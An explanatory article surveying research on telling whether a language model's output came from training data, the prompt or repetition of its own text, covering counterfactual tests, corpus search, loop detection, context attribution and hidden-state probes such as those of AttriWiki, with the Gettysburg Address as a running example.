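# Telling from a language model's internal signals whether its output came from training data, the prompt or repetition of its own text

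## The three sources and how a model produces a token

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. The model takes in a stretch of text, computes a probability for every token that could come next, and adds one of those tokens to the end. The finished text doesn't record why the model added a given token. Quite different computations can produce the same sentence, and researchers who study attribution try to work out which of them took place, either from the text alone or from the model's internal signals, which are the numbers it computes while producing the text.

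A language model can produce the same words from any of three sources. For example, it can write the opening of Lincoln's Gettysburg Address, "Four score and seven years ago our fathers brought forth", from memory because its training data contained the speech. It can copy the line from a document that a user pasted into the prompt. Or it can get stuck repeating itself and write the line a tenth time because its nine earlier copies are in the text it is continuing.

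Several groups have practical reasons to want to know where a model's output came from. Companies often run chatbots on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches relevant documents and places them in the prompt, and they want to know whether an answer came from those documents or from the model's training data. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) opens with Air Canada, which was held liable after its chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. People who trace leaked or copyrighted text need to know, for example, whether a model took a phone number from its training data or from what the user had just typed. Evaluators worry about contamination, where test questions were in the training data and a high score reflects recall.

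Engineers also need to debug loops, where a model keeps repeating its own text. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave competition mathematics problems to open reasoning models, which write out their working at length before answering. The small model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses when it always took the most probable token, compared with 4% for its larger teacher model, QwQ-32B. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) links such repetitive steps to lower accuracy and wasted computation.

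### From tokens to a probability

The network first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at one token position after a given layer is that position's hidden state. Each layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and a feed-forward network (FFN, also called the MLP), and *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update in one line:

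$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^{l}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is what the attention heads contribute and $f_i^{l}$ is what the FFN contributes. Each layer adds to the hidden state rather than overwriting it, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a query vector $q$ at the current position and compares it with a key vector from every position up to that point. The better the match, the larger the weight that position gets. The head then adds up a third set of vectors, the values, in those proportions. In the notation of Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, with the weights written as $\alpha$,

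$$\alpha = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{K^{\top} q}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \Delta h = W_O V \alpha$$

where the columns of $K$ and $V$ are the keys and values, $d_k$ is the length of a key, softmax turns any list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one, and $W_O$ maps the result back into the residual stream. One kind of head, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it, which is as useful for copying a document as it is for getting stuck.

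The FFN processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's hidden state by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the final hidden state $h$ into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Leaving out a rescaling step, the next-token distribution is $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U h)$. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Other procedures draw one at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often they pick less probable tokens.

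The chosen token then joins the text and the whole computation runs again. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, write the $i$th token of a response as a draw

$$r_i \sim p(\,\cdot \mid C, Q, r_{<i})$$

where $C$ stands for the tokens of the supplied documents, $Q$ for those of the question and $r_{<i}$ for the response so far. All of these tokens together are the context. The response so far sits in the same list as the documents, so any head that can copy from a document can copy from the model's own output too.

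Although only the heads move information between positions, strong activity in the heads does not reliably indicate copying, and strong activity in the FFNs does not reliably indicate memory. In the usual design, the FFN receives a hidden state to which the heads of the same layer have already added, so it works partly on copied material. The matrices inside each head are also learned in training. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes both kinds of layer as reading from and writing to the same stream. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can still estimate how much each component added in favour of a given token, and one method converts these contributions into shares of that token's probability.

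The other main tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read some property off a hidden state. They run the model on many prompts for which they already know the right label, save the hidden state at a chosen token, and fit the classifier to predict the label from the saved vectors. The model's own weights stay fixed throughout. The simplest probe of Brink and colleagues is a logistic regression on the final layer,

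$$p = \sigma(w^{\top} h_L + b)$$

where $h_L$ is the hidden state, $w$ and $b$ are the numbers that the probe learns, $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and $p$ is the estimated probability that the answer came from memory rather than the prompt. A probe that works shows that the hidden state carries information about the label. It does not show that the model's later computation makes any use of that information. And it inherits whatever its makers meant by the label, so everything hangs on what it means for a line to come from somewhere.

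### Defining a source by what would change

The usual way to decide where an output came from is to change one thing, keep the rest the same, and see whether the output changes. This counterfactual test takes a different form for each of the three sources.

**Training data.** The Gettysburg line came from training if the model would not have written it had the passage been absent from its training data. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, made this idea measurable:

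$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\big[M(A(S), x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\big[M(A(S), x)\big]$$

$S$ is a random subset of the training documents, $A(S)$ is the model trained on it, and $M$ is how accurately that model predicts each next token of document $x$. The first term averages $M$ over models whose training included $x$, and the second over models whose training did not. The experiments used 400 models of about 112 million parameters for each of three text collections, with each model trained on a random quarter of the documents. A news report in capital letters scored 0.65. Two near-identical bulletins about stock options scored about 0.04, even though models easily reproduce such text, because removing one copy from the training data leaves the others.

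The Gettysburg Address is surely an extreme case of this. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) reports a search for the training sequences that most influenced a 52-billion-parameter model's continuation of the speech, using a technique that estimates the effect of a training example without retraining. The top result was a religious text that quotes the speech, with "upon this continent" where the prompt had "on this continent". Deleting that one document would hardly have stopped the model from reciting the speech. For a famous text, "the passage was absent" therefore has to mean that every copy was absent, including those with variant wording, which makes the experiment hard to run. In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) define the effect of removing a whole set of examples at once, which is the effect this experiment needs to measure.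 They note that repeated retraining is computationally prohibitive for large language models, so they estimate the effect by assuming that it is roughly the sum of the effects of removing each example. That assumption fits a heavily duplicated speech poorly, because removing all the copies may have a large effect even if removing any single copy has almost none.

**The prompt.** The line came from the supplied document if removing the document makes the line much less probable. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measure the drop as

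$$\log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C', Q)$$

where $R$ is the response, $Q$ the question, $C$ the full set of supplied text and $C'$ the same text without the passage under suspicion. This costs one more run of the model, which makes it by far the easier counterfactual to test.

**Repetition.** The tenth copy of a line came from repetition if editing the earlier copies changes what the model writes next. The same difference in log-probability measures the effect, with the change made to the response so far instead of the documents. Replacing the nine earlier copies with unrelated sentences is a better test than deleting them. Deletion returns the model to the point where it first wrote the line, and it may well write the line again, from memory or from the prompt. Replacement avoids that problem but leaves the model a rather odd text to continue.

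A loop also needs a formal definition. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, say that a sequence of tokens $w_1, w_2, \dots$ cycles with length $n$ if there is a position $T$ such that

$$w_t = w_{t+n} \quad \text{for all } t \ge T$$

If the Gettysburg line takes up 35 tokens, $n$ is 35 and $T$ is the position where the first copy begins. The definition describes a text that never ends, but real outputs do end, so researchers pick a cutoff for how much repetition counts as a loop. Mahaut and Franzon kept outputs in which a cycle of more than one token repeated at least twice. Pipis and colleagues count a response as looping if some run of 30 tokens appears in it at least 20 times, even if the copies are not back to back. Ten Gettysburg lines in a row are a loop under the first rule but not the second.

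### Wording, facts and supporting documents

"From memory" covers both verbatim memorisation and factual recall, which researchers study separately. Verbatim memorisation is the ability to reproduce a passage of training text word for word. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) tests for it by prompting a model with the first part of a training text and checking whether it generates the rest exactly. Recalling a fact requires no particular wording. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) distinguishes knowing that Paris is France's capital, which means being able to apply that information, from memorising the exact sentence that states it.

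Reciting the Gettysburg Address is different from answering who gave it. A model trained without any copy of the speech would presumably still learn from history books that Lincoln spoke at Gettysburg. Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained models on documents about invented events and found signs that the two abilities develop under different conditions. They settled on batches in which 5% of the samples were invented documents, because at 50% and 100% the models seemed to memorise the wording without any visible period of generalising from it. The two abilities also raise different concerns. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) associates exact reproduction with privacy risks and data leakage, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues associate it with copyright concerns. A probe trained on recalled names, like the one Brink and colleagues used, may or may not recognise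 a recited speech, so researchers need to test it on recitation too.

If a model outputs the Gettysburg Address, finding the speech in its training data shows that a document agrees with the output, but not that the model recited it from training. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call finding such a document corroborative attribution, even when the match is word for word. Contributive attribution identifies the source that drove the output. If a different model produced the same sentence, the same documents would corroborate it, but the contributing source could be different. Worledge and colleagues suggest that a case of memorisation might need both kinds of attribution, with a training text that matches the output exactly and also had a large influence on it.

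A search for support and a contributive method can give different results. Cohen-Wang and colleagues observe that if a model misreads a supplied document and writes something false, the search may find nothing, while a contributive method would identify the sentence that the model misread. The term "contributive" has broadened over time. Worledge and colleagues applied it only to training sources, Cohen-Wang and colleagues extended it to parts of the prompt, and Brink and colleagues use it for the choice between prompt and memory.

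### Why the labels overlap

In a literal sense, everything a model writes comes from its weights, because even the attention heads that copy Lincoln's words from a supplied document use matrices that training produced. The label "from the weights" is meaningful only when it refers to information stored in training, which researchers call parametric knowledge, rather than to the general ability to copy. Finding the text in the training data doesn't prove that the model recalled it. *Guess or Recall?* (Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, 2025) distinguishes between memorised passages that a model recalls because the training set contained many copies and passages that it can guess with ordinary language-modelling ability. A model could probably complete a numbered list or a stock legal phrase even if that particular one was not in its training data.

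The distinction between prompt and repetition is even less clear, because each generated token becomes part of the context for the next. Mahaut and Franzon built prompts that already contained a sequence twice, and the models kept repeating it. The first generated copy can only have followed the prompt, but by the tenth, the context contains two copies from the prompt and nine that the model generated. A loop can also begin with training data. A model may recite the Gettysburg line once from memory and then keep repeating it, in which case the tenth copy comes immediately from the earlier copies but originally from training, like the first.

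Sometimes two sources are each enough to produce the same output. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) retells a standard example from the philosophy of causation, in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment and the bottle shatters. It would still have shattered without either one of the throws, so by a simple counterfactual test neither throw was a cause. The same test misses both sources when a model has memorised the Gettysburg Address and also has it in the prompt. Without the document, the model would still recite the speech from memory, and without the speech in its training data, it would still copy it from the prompt.

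Mueller makes this argument about neurons and attention heads, but one caveat also applies to training data and prompts. Causes in a neural network often add up instead of being fully redundant, so removing one may still measurably lower the probability of the output even when the words stay the same. This is a good reason to compare probabilities as well as sentences, though that may not be enough when both sources push the probability close to one. Mueller also recommends the reverse test of adding a suspected cause where it was absent and seeing whether the behaviour appears.

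Brink and colleagues avoid the problem at the labelling stage. They refer to the dominant source of an answer, and they try to build training examples in which only one source is available. They remove a name from the passage if the model can already supply it from memory, and leave it in otherwise. The Gettysburg Address can provide a clean example of memory if the speech is left out of the prompt, but a clean example of copying needs a text that the model has not memorised.

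## What can be learned without looking inside the model

A classifier that reads hidden states is worth building only if it beats simpler checks. Anyone with the prompt and the output can compare them and look for repeated text within the output. Someone who also has the training corpus can search it for the output, and someone who can run the model can rerun it on an altered prompt. These checks already settle many cases, including most verbatim loops, so the classifier has to do better on the rest.

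### Matching the prompt and finding cycles

The simplest check is to search the prompt for the words of the output. If a user has pasted in the Gettysburg Address and the model writes its opening line, a string search will find that line in the prompt. This match supports the idea that the model copied the line, but doesn't prove it. A failed search is more informative, because if the prompt contains nothing close to the line, the model can't have copied it from there.

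A cycle detector looks for repeats within the output. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) count a loop when a span of at least four tokens occurs at least five times in a row and the copies together cover at least 60 tokens. A repeated 35-token line from the Gettysburg Address meets this rule from the fifth copy on. Small variations can cause a detector that requires exact repeats to miss a loop. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes a loop in which each line began with a new number and ended with either "Minor" or "Major". A detector that looked for exact token cycles missed it, but a second one that looked for repeated phrases caught it. Reasoning models can also repeat the same reasoning in different words, and *Circular Reasoning* notes that methods designed for repeated phrases miss such loops.

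Rules that read only the text can detect verbatim loops about as well as probes that read a model's activations. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts, sampled from three open models. It scored each method by AUC, the probability that the method ranks a random looping response above a random normal one, where 0.5 is chance. A rule that measures how many recent tokens repeat earlier ones scored 0.997 to 0.998 on finished responses, and probes on the models' own activations scored 0.992 to 0.999. Even a rule that only checked whether the response had hit the length limit scored about 0.999, largely because the study labels a response degenerate only if it loops until that limit.

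The probes mainly added earlier warning. On the model Apertus-8B, the probe's first alarm came before the loop began in 66% of cases, compared with 30% for the best text rule and 25% for random alarms.

Detecting a cycle also doesn't show whether the repetition is a fault. If a user asks for Lincoln's line ten times, the correct output is a cycle. Chen and Wang tested DRY, a sampling rule that penalises any token that would extend a verbatim match with earlier text. When users asked for verbatim repetition, DRY cut the rate of successful completion from above 90% to about 10%. De Negri and colleagues labelled requested repetition as healthy but did not test whether their probes could distinguish it from a loop.

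### Perplexity

Some systems report the probability of each token they generate, which gives an outside observer one more signal. Perplexity summarises these probabilities over a text of $n$ tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a probability of 1. A perplexity of 10 means its predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. A speech the model has memorized has low perplexity because each next word is nearly certain.

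Loops have low perplexity too. Chen and Wang fed sentences repeated up to 200 times to eleven models and recorded the probability of each repeated token. The median probability was above 0.9 from the first repetition, and after 200 repetitions it was above 0.99 in every model. De Negri and colleagues found that a model's average confidence over recent tokens separated loops from ordinary answers to questions with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.996. Confidence would probably do much worse at separating a loop from a recited speech, since it is close to its maximum in both.

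In *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (ACL Student Research Workshop, 2025) tested how often low perplexity coincides with verbatim recall. They used Pythia-6.9B, whose training corpus, The Pile, is public. They prompted it with quotes of 20 to 40 tokens from Wikipedia articles on genetics, nuclear physics, drugs and cryptography, and generated five continuations of each. They kept the stretches in which every token had a probability of at least 0.9, cut them into overlapping six-token windows and searched The Pile for each window.

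Of the 4,701 windows, 41% had an exact match in the training data, ranging from 25% for nuclear physics to 67% for drugs. The model therefore gave high probability to a lot of text that the search did not find there. The search may have missed some matches because its index split text into tokens differently from the model. But one of the unmatched windows was "the exchanged keys are computationally indistinguishable from", which looks like ordinary predictable prose.

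The 41% probably overstates recall as well. About 21% of the windows repeated the prompt, and the prompts came from The Pile, so text that the model copied from the prompt should match the corpus too. Wuhrmann and colleagues describe these repeats as a subset of the matched windows, which would make them about half of all matches and more than four in five of those for cryptography. In one sample output, the model copied its prompt about cryptographic standards and then began repeating itself, so the same words appeared in the corpus, the prompt and the earlier output.

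The effect of the 0.9 cutoff also depends on the sampling temperature, because the study calculated probabilities after applying the temperature. On the genetics prompts, lowering it from 0.7 to 0.2 raised the number of windows from 1,337 to 8,787, while the share with a match fell only from 36% to 33%.

### Searching the training corpus

A sorted index makes it fast to search a whole training corpus. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built such a search for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, whose training data is public. The data for the largest of these models contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The index lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that begins there, so all the places where "Four score and seven" begins are next to each other. A search can repeatedly halve the part of the list left to check, which takes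 about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion entries.

For each position in a response, OLMoTrace finds the longest stretch that appears word for word in the training data. It discards any stretch that lies inside a longer one and keeps those with the rarest tokens, about 23 stretches for a typical response of 458 tokens. It retrieves up to ten documents for each remaining stretch, merges overlapping results and ranks the documents by relevance to the conversation. A search takes 4.46 seconds on average.

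OLMoTrace would surely find the Gettysburg Address in the training data, but its matching step uses only the response, so it would highlight the same words whether the model had recited the speech from memory or copied it from the prompt. Liu and colleagues themselves warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the output. The speech must also appear in far more than ten documents, and OLMoTrace picks ten of them at random.

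A failed search does not rule out a training source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name breaks an exact match, and the true source often no longer ranked first on passages longer than 15 tokens.

Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, also use the public OLMo data. They count how often people, places and other entities are named in the corpus, write multiple-choice questions about them, and compare the counts with the model's answers and hidden states. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 87% of questions about frequent entities correctly and 54% of those about entities that appeared exactly once; guessing would get 25%. For the rare entities, a probe on the hidden states scored 84% at separating correct from incorrect answers. Ye and colleagues take this as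 a sign that the model stores rare facts it fails to express, but they caution that the absolute values of their measures are not directly comparable.

In LUMOS, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 80% to 83% on questions about facts in its training data and about 44% on questions about events after its release. Part of this gap comes from how the questions were chosen. To guard against contamination, LUMOS excluded every recent question that any of three models had answered correctly even once in eleven attempts, which left the hardest ones. A gap remained without this filter, though its size varied. For the Gettysburg Address, a count of mentions in the training data would show that the model had plenty of opportunity to learn about the speech. LUMOS doesn't trace the source of any particular output.

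### Rerunning the model without part of the prompt

Of the four checks, only the rerun tests a cause. It uses the drop in log-probability introduced earlier, and testing $n$ passages separately takes $n$ extra runs. ContextCite (Cohen-Wang and colleagues) needs fewer runs. It removes random sets of sentences and fits a linear formula that uses which sentences remain to predict the log-odds of the response. Each sentence's coefficient is its score. Usually only a few sentences matter, so the fit pushes most coefficients to zero. In one example, 32 reruns were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

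A linear formula assumes that the effects of passages add up. They don't if the prompt contains the Gettysburg Address twice, for the same reason as with duplicated training documents. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, point out that fitted formulas can fail when passages interact. They offer a method that estimates the effect of deleting each token to within an error proportional to $\varepsilon$, using on the order of

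$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}$$

model evaluations, however long the prompt is. It gets the first-order effect of every token from the model's gradients, estimates the remaining terms from random samples, and reruns the model for the few tokens whose estimates are least certain. The guarantee holds only if the higher-order terms shrink fast enough, and the experiments used a small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Even a perfect answer wouldn't help with the duplicated speech, as deleting one piece at a time really does have almost no effect there.

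These methods need token probabilities, and Liaw and colleagues' method also needs gradients. A cruder version works on text alone. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) removes each component of a prompt in turn, samples five answers each time and counts how many differ from the original answer. In an arithmetic puzzle, removing the quantities changed only one of the five answers. Five samples can miss a shift in probability that leaves most answers unchanged.

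### The Gettysburg Address under all four checks

Suppose that a model writes the Gettysburg line in three situations: with no document, with the speech in the prompt, and as the tenth copy in a loop that began from memory. The checks should give roughly these results:

| Check | No document | Speech in the prompt | Tenth copy in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search of the prompt | No match | Match | No match |
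| Cycle detector | No cycle | No cycle | Cycle |
| Search of the training corpus | Match | Match | Match |
| Rerun | No document to remove | Large drop only if the model needs the document | Probably a large drop at the start of the line if other text replaces the nine copies |

The corpus search gives the same result every time. When the speech is in the prompt, both text searches find it, so they can't show which source the output came from.

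Rerunning the model without the document shows how much the line's probability depends on it. Suppose the line has a probability of 0.98 with the document in the prompt. If the document is a private letter that the model never saw in training, removing it might lower the probability to one in a trillion, a drop of about 28 in natural logarithms, so the model clearly needed it. If the document is the Gettysburg Address, the probability might fall only to 0.95, a drop of 0.03. This shows that the model can write the line from memory, but not that it did so the first time, when its attention heads may have copied it from the document.

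The wording of the request also affects how much the response's probability drops when the document is removed. If the user asked for the first line of an attached document that opens with the Gettysburg Address, a model without the document has no reason to begin with those words, so the drop is large. But each token is scored given the response so far. Once "Four score and seven" is in place, the model can recall the rest from training, so nearly all of the drop falls on the opening words. The document determined which text the model wrote, but most of the words could have come from either the document or training data. A single score for the whole response doesn't show this, so comparing the drop token by token is better.

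Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested four attribution methods, including ContextCite, on this kind of overlap. They trained three open models further on a set of cybersecurity documents, built prompts that mixed three passages from those documents with three from documents outside the set, and adapted each method to label the passages by source. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. Scores from the three methods based on the response's probability also fell after the extra training, so a low score can mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that the model already knows what it says.

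The near-chance result is weaker evidence against the method than it seems, because the labels record which passages were in the extra training data, not which source the model used. Every passage was in the prompt, including those labelled as training knowledge, and the model may have copied from any of them. A method that always identified the source correctly could therefore still score poorly on this test.

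To test whether the model is copying the document or recalling the text from training, researchers can change the document instead of removing it. If the pasted speech begins "Four score and eight years ago", a model that writes "eight" followed the document, and one that writes "seven" relied on memory. Researchers can also compare the hidden states from the runs with the original and altered documents. But the altered document creates a knowledge conflict that the original prompt didn't have, and a model that copies "eight" when the document and its memory differ may still have relied on memory when they matched.

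## Probes trained to tell prompt from memory

If a prompt includes a copy of the Gettysburg Address with "seven" changed to "eight", the model's answer shows whether it followed the prompt or its training data. Researchers have used the same method with thousands of simple facts. They write prompts that contradict facts the model learned in training, record which version it repeats, and train a probe to predict this from the model's activations. A later design avoids contradictions by giving the model only one usable source at a time. Its probes are more accurate, but they may partly detect how familiar a name is, or whether it appears in the prompt, instead of where the model got the name.

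### Contradicting what the model knows

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, built their prompts from ParaRel, a collection of facts that each consist of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Goodreads", "is owned by" and "Amazon". They first had each model complete the statement on its own and recorded its answer as stored knowledge, whether or not it was true. Then they replaced the object with each of the three objects of the same type that the model rated least probable. Each prompt gives the altered statement, then repeats it without the object, as in "Goodreads is owned by Microsoft. Goodreads is owned by". They labeled the example "context" if the model wrote "Microsoft" and "memory" if it wrote "Amazon". The small model Phi-1.5 wrote "Amazon". Mistral-7B repeated "Connecticut" after a prompt stating that Connecticut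 was the capital of the Kingdom of Hungary.

Each probe was a linear classifier trained on the activations of one component in one layer at one of three tokens: the planted object, the subject of the question, or the relation at the end of the question. Tighidet and colleagues used four models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and tested each probe on a group of relations left out of its training. They kept equal numbers of both labels, so guessing would score 50%. The best probe scored 87%, on Pythia-1.4B at the end of the question. The models answered from the false statement much more often than from memory, so balancing the labels meant discarding most of the context examples. The scores depended on which examples were kept, with a standard deviation of up to 11 points in some cases.

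They also discarded any answer that matched neither the planted object nor the recorded one, which excluded some real cases of recall. For example, after a sentence that put the capital of Harney County in Taiwan, Llama3-8B answered "Burns". Burns is the real county seat and does not appear in the prompt, so the answer must have come from memory. But the model's recorded answer was "Oregon", so they discarded the example. A model's training data can also contradict itself, which *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) calls intra-memory conflict. One recorded answer is therefore only a rough guide to what a model has stored.

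### What the contradiction adds

Brink and colleagues object that this design confuses the source of an answer with how the model resolved a conflict, because every prompt involves two incompatible answers. A probe could score well by detecting that the model was overriding a false statement, and that signal would be absent for an ordinary prompt whose document agrees with the model's memory.

Results from Tighidet and colleagues partly support this objection. Their probes could predict the source at the planted object, before the model had read the question. The model can't have drawn an answer from either source by then, so the probes must have detected something that predicts the choice, such as how implausible the statement was.

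How well known the subject is also partly predicts whether the model answers from memory or from context. Tighidet and colleagues counted how often each subject appears in The Pile and found that subjects tended to be more common when the model answered from memory. As a control, they trained a probe on the first token of the prompt, which scored about 50%. This control doesn't rule out much, because the first token is often only a fragment of the subject, such as "The" in "The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention".

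Some evidence also suggests that models use particular components to handle conflicts between the prompt and their memory. *MemoReason* (2026) describes a 2025 follow-up by Tighidet and others, which identified neurons that help suppress copying from the context. Disabling these neurons changed how models behaved in such conflicts. A probe trained only on conflicts may be detecting this suppression.

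On the other hand, a signal learned from conflicts can be useful elsewhere. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, took questions that a model answered correctly on its own but incorrectly after a false passage. They averaged the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, once for the questions alone and once for the questions with their passages, and used the difference to change the model's later answers:

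$$v = \bar h_{\text{alone}} - \bar h_{\text{passage}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

$h$ is the hidden state in a new run, and $\alpha$ sets how far to push it. A positive $\alpha$ should move the model towards its memory, and a negative one towards the passage. On NQ-Swap, a set of questions with altered passages, pushing towards memory raised the share of answers from memory from 33% to 81% for Gemma-2-9B, but only from 47% to 55% for Qwen3-8B. A control direction made from random splits of the data had almost no effect.

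Reversing the same direction improved how well models used retrieved documents, past conversations and explicit rules, so it seems to be related to using the prompt in general. Lou and colleagues also derived directions from passages that agreed with the model's answer or were irrelevant, but the direction from conflicting passages had the strongest effect on which source the model followed. Conflict therefore seems to add something of its own, and a probe for everyday use should probably be trained on prompts without conflict.

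### Giving the model one source at a time

Brink and colleagues built such prompts with a pipeline called AttriWiki. They began with 20,000 Wikipedia pages and used software to find named entities, such as people, places and organisations, in each passage. They dropped names too similar to the page title. They then told GPT-4o-mini, a commercial language model, to choose up to three names per passage and to include both well-known and lesser-known ones.

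Next they tested in three ways whether the model under study could produce each name without seeing it. For King Henry III, in a passage about the Battle of Evesham, the first test was a dialogue in which Alice can't remember who was king of England at the time and Bob is about to tell her. The second was a plain question, and the third was the passage itself, cut off just before the king's name. A name counted as known if the model gave it or a close synonym in any of the three tests.

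For a known name, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the passage without it, so that the model under study would have to recall it. For an unknown name, the passage kept that name but omitted a different one, so that an omission alone would not reveal the label. GPT-4o-mini then added an unfinished sentence that the name would complete, such as "The author of the novel Frankenstein is named", and the model under study completed it. This produced 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Adding Qwen to the existing pipeline cost $2.33 in GPT-4o-mini fees, and running each model took about ten hours on one graphics processor.

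The labels depend on the three tests. A model that fails all of them may still have stored the name, since the LUMOS results suggest that models hold rare facts they can't express. The model may therefore have relied partly on memory in some of the context examples.

### The probes and their scores

While the model wrote its completion, Brink and colleagues saved the hidden states from every layer at two positions, the first generated token and the last token of the name. For "Mary Shelley", these might be "Mary" and "Shelley". Their simplest probe, described earlier, uses only the final layer. A better one learns how much weight to give each layer:

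$$\beta = \mathrm{softmax}(\theta), \qquad \bar h = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \beta_\ell h_\ell, \qquad p = \sigma(w^{\top} \bar h + b)$$

The probe has one learned number $\theta_\ell$ per layer. It sums the hidden states $h_\ell$ in the proportions $\beta_\ell$ and applies the same logistic formula as before, learning $\theta$, $w$ and $b$ together. In models with 28 or 32 layers, nearly all of the weight went to layers 10 to 24. Another probe replaces the linear formula with a small neural network.

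The scores below are macro-F1. F1 combines precision (the share of the probe's labels for a class that are right) with recall (the share of that class's examples that the probe labels correctly), and macro-F1 is the average of the two classes' F1 scores. A perfect probe scores 1. The ranges cover the three models, and no Wikipedia page supplied both training and test examples.

| Probe | First generated token | Last token of the name |
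|---|---|---|
| Final layer, linear | 0.84 | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| Weighted layers, linear | 0.91 to 0.92 | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| Weighted layers, small network | 0.92 to 0.93 | 0.95 to 0.96 |

Brink and colleagues then tested the weighted linear probe on other datasets without retraining it. SQuAD contains questions about paragraphs that include the answer. The researchers left out questions that a model could answer without the paragraph, so the right label was always "context", and the probe gave it in 92% to over 99% of cases. WebQuestions contains factual questions with no paragraph, so the right label was always "memory", and the probe gave it in 96% to over 99% of cases. A probe that always gave the same label would fail one of these tests, but a probe that detected only whether the prompt contained a paragraph would pass both.

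The conflict prompts of Tighidet and colleagues are a harder test because they all have the same form. On these prompts, the AttriWiki probe had a macro-F1 of 0.77 to 0.81, compared with 0.64 to 0.76 for the best single-layer probe of the earlier design. The AttriWiki probe evidently did not need to be trained on conflicts to do reasonably well on them.

The comparison doesn't show that avoiding conflicts caused the improvement, though. The AttriWiki probe also combines all the layers, and it reads the first generated token, after the model has already written "Amazon" or "Microsoft", while the earlier probe reads the last token of the prompt.

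The results also depended on the type of fact. The AttriWiki probe scored 0.76 to 0.84 on geographic facts, but on facts about companies, products and jobs it scored only 0.37 for Mistral, 0.54 for Llama and 0.63 for Qwen. The earlier probe scored higher on this second group for Qwen, at 0.76. Brink and colleagues attribute the low scores to their training data, which contains almost no facts about who owns which product. A company like Air Canada would probably have to train a probe on documents like its own.

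### Known names and copied names

AttriWiki's main weakness is how it builds its two classes. The answer to every memory example is a name the model knows, and the answer to every context example is a name the model failed to produce in three attempts. One passage can supply both kinds of prompt, but not for the same name. A probe could therefore do well by detecting whether the model recognises the name, even if it detects nothing about whether the model took that name from memory or from the prompt.

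*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looked for internal signals of whether a model can recall facts about an entity. It used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a hidden state down into many features, only a few of them active at a time. In Gemma 2, one feature was active almost only on known entities, such as "Michael Jordan", and another almost only on unknown ones, such as "Michael Joordan". Both worked for basketball players, films, cities and songs. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model refuse to answer nearly every question about unknown entities, and even one about a famous basketball player.

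Ferrando and colleagues found these features at the last token of the name, which is also where the AttriWiki probes score highest. Brink and colleagues suggest that a probe at this position may focus on the name itself. At the first generated token, the model may have written only part of the name, so the probe has less to recognise. The linear probe still scores above 0.91 there, but a first name or the first half of a place name can also be familiar to the model.

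The passages also differ between the classes. Brink and colleagues trained classifiers on only the text of the passages, and these reached a macro-F1 of 0.65 to 0.68. Context passages had more phrases such as "born in", and memory passages had more words for countries and nationalities. So some of the probe's score could come from the topic, though not most of it.

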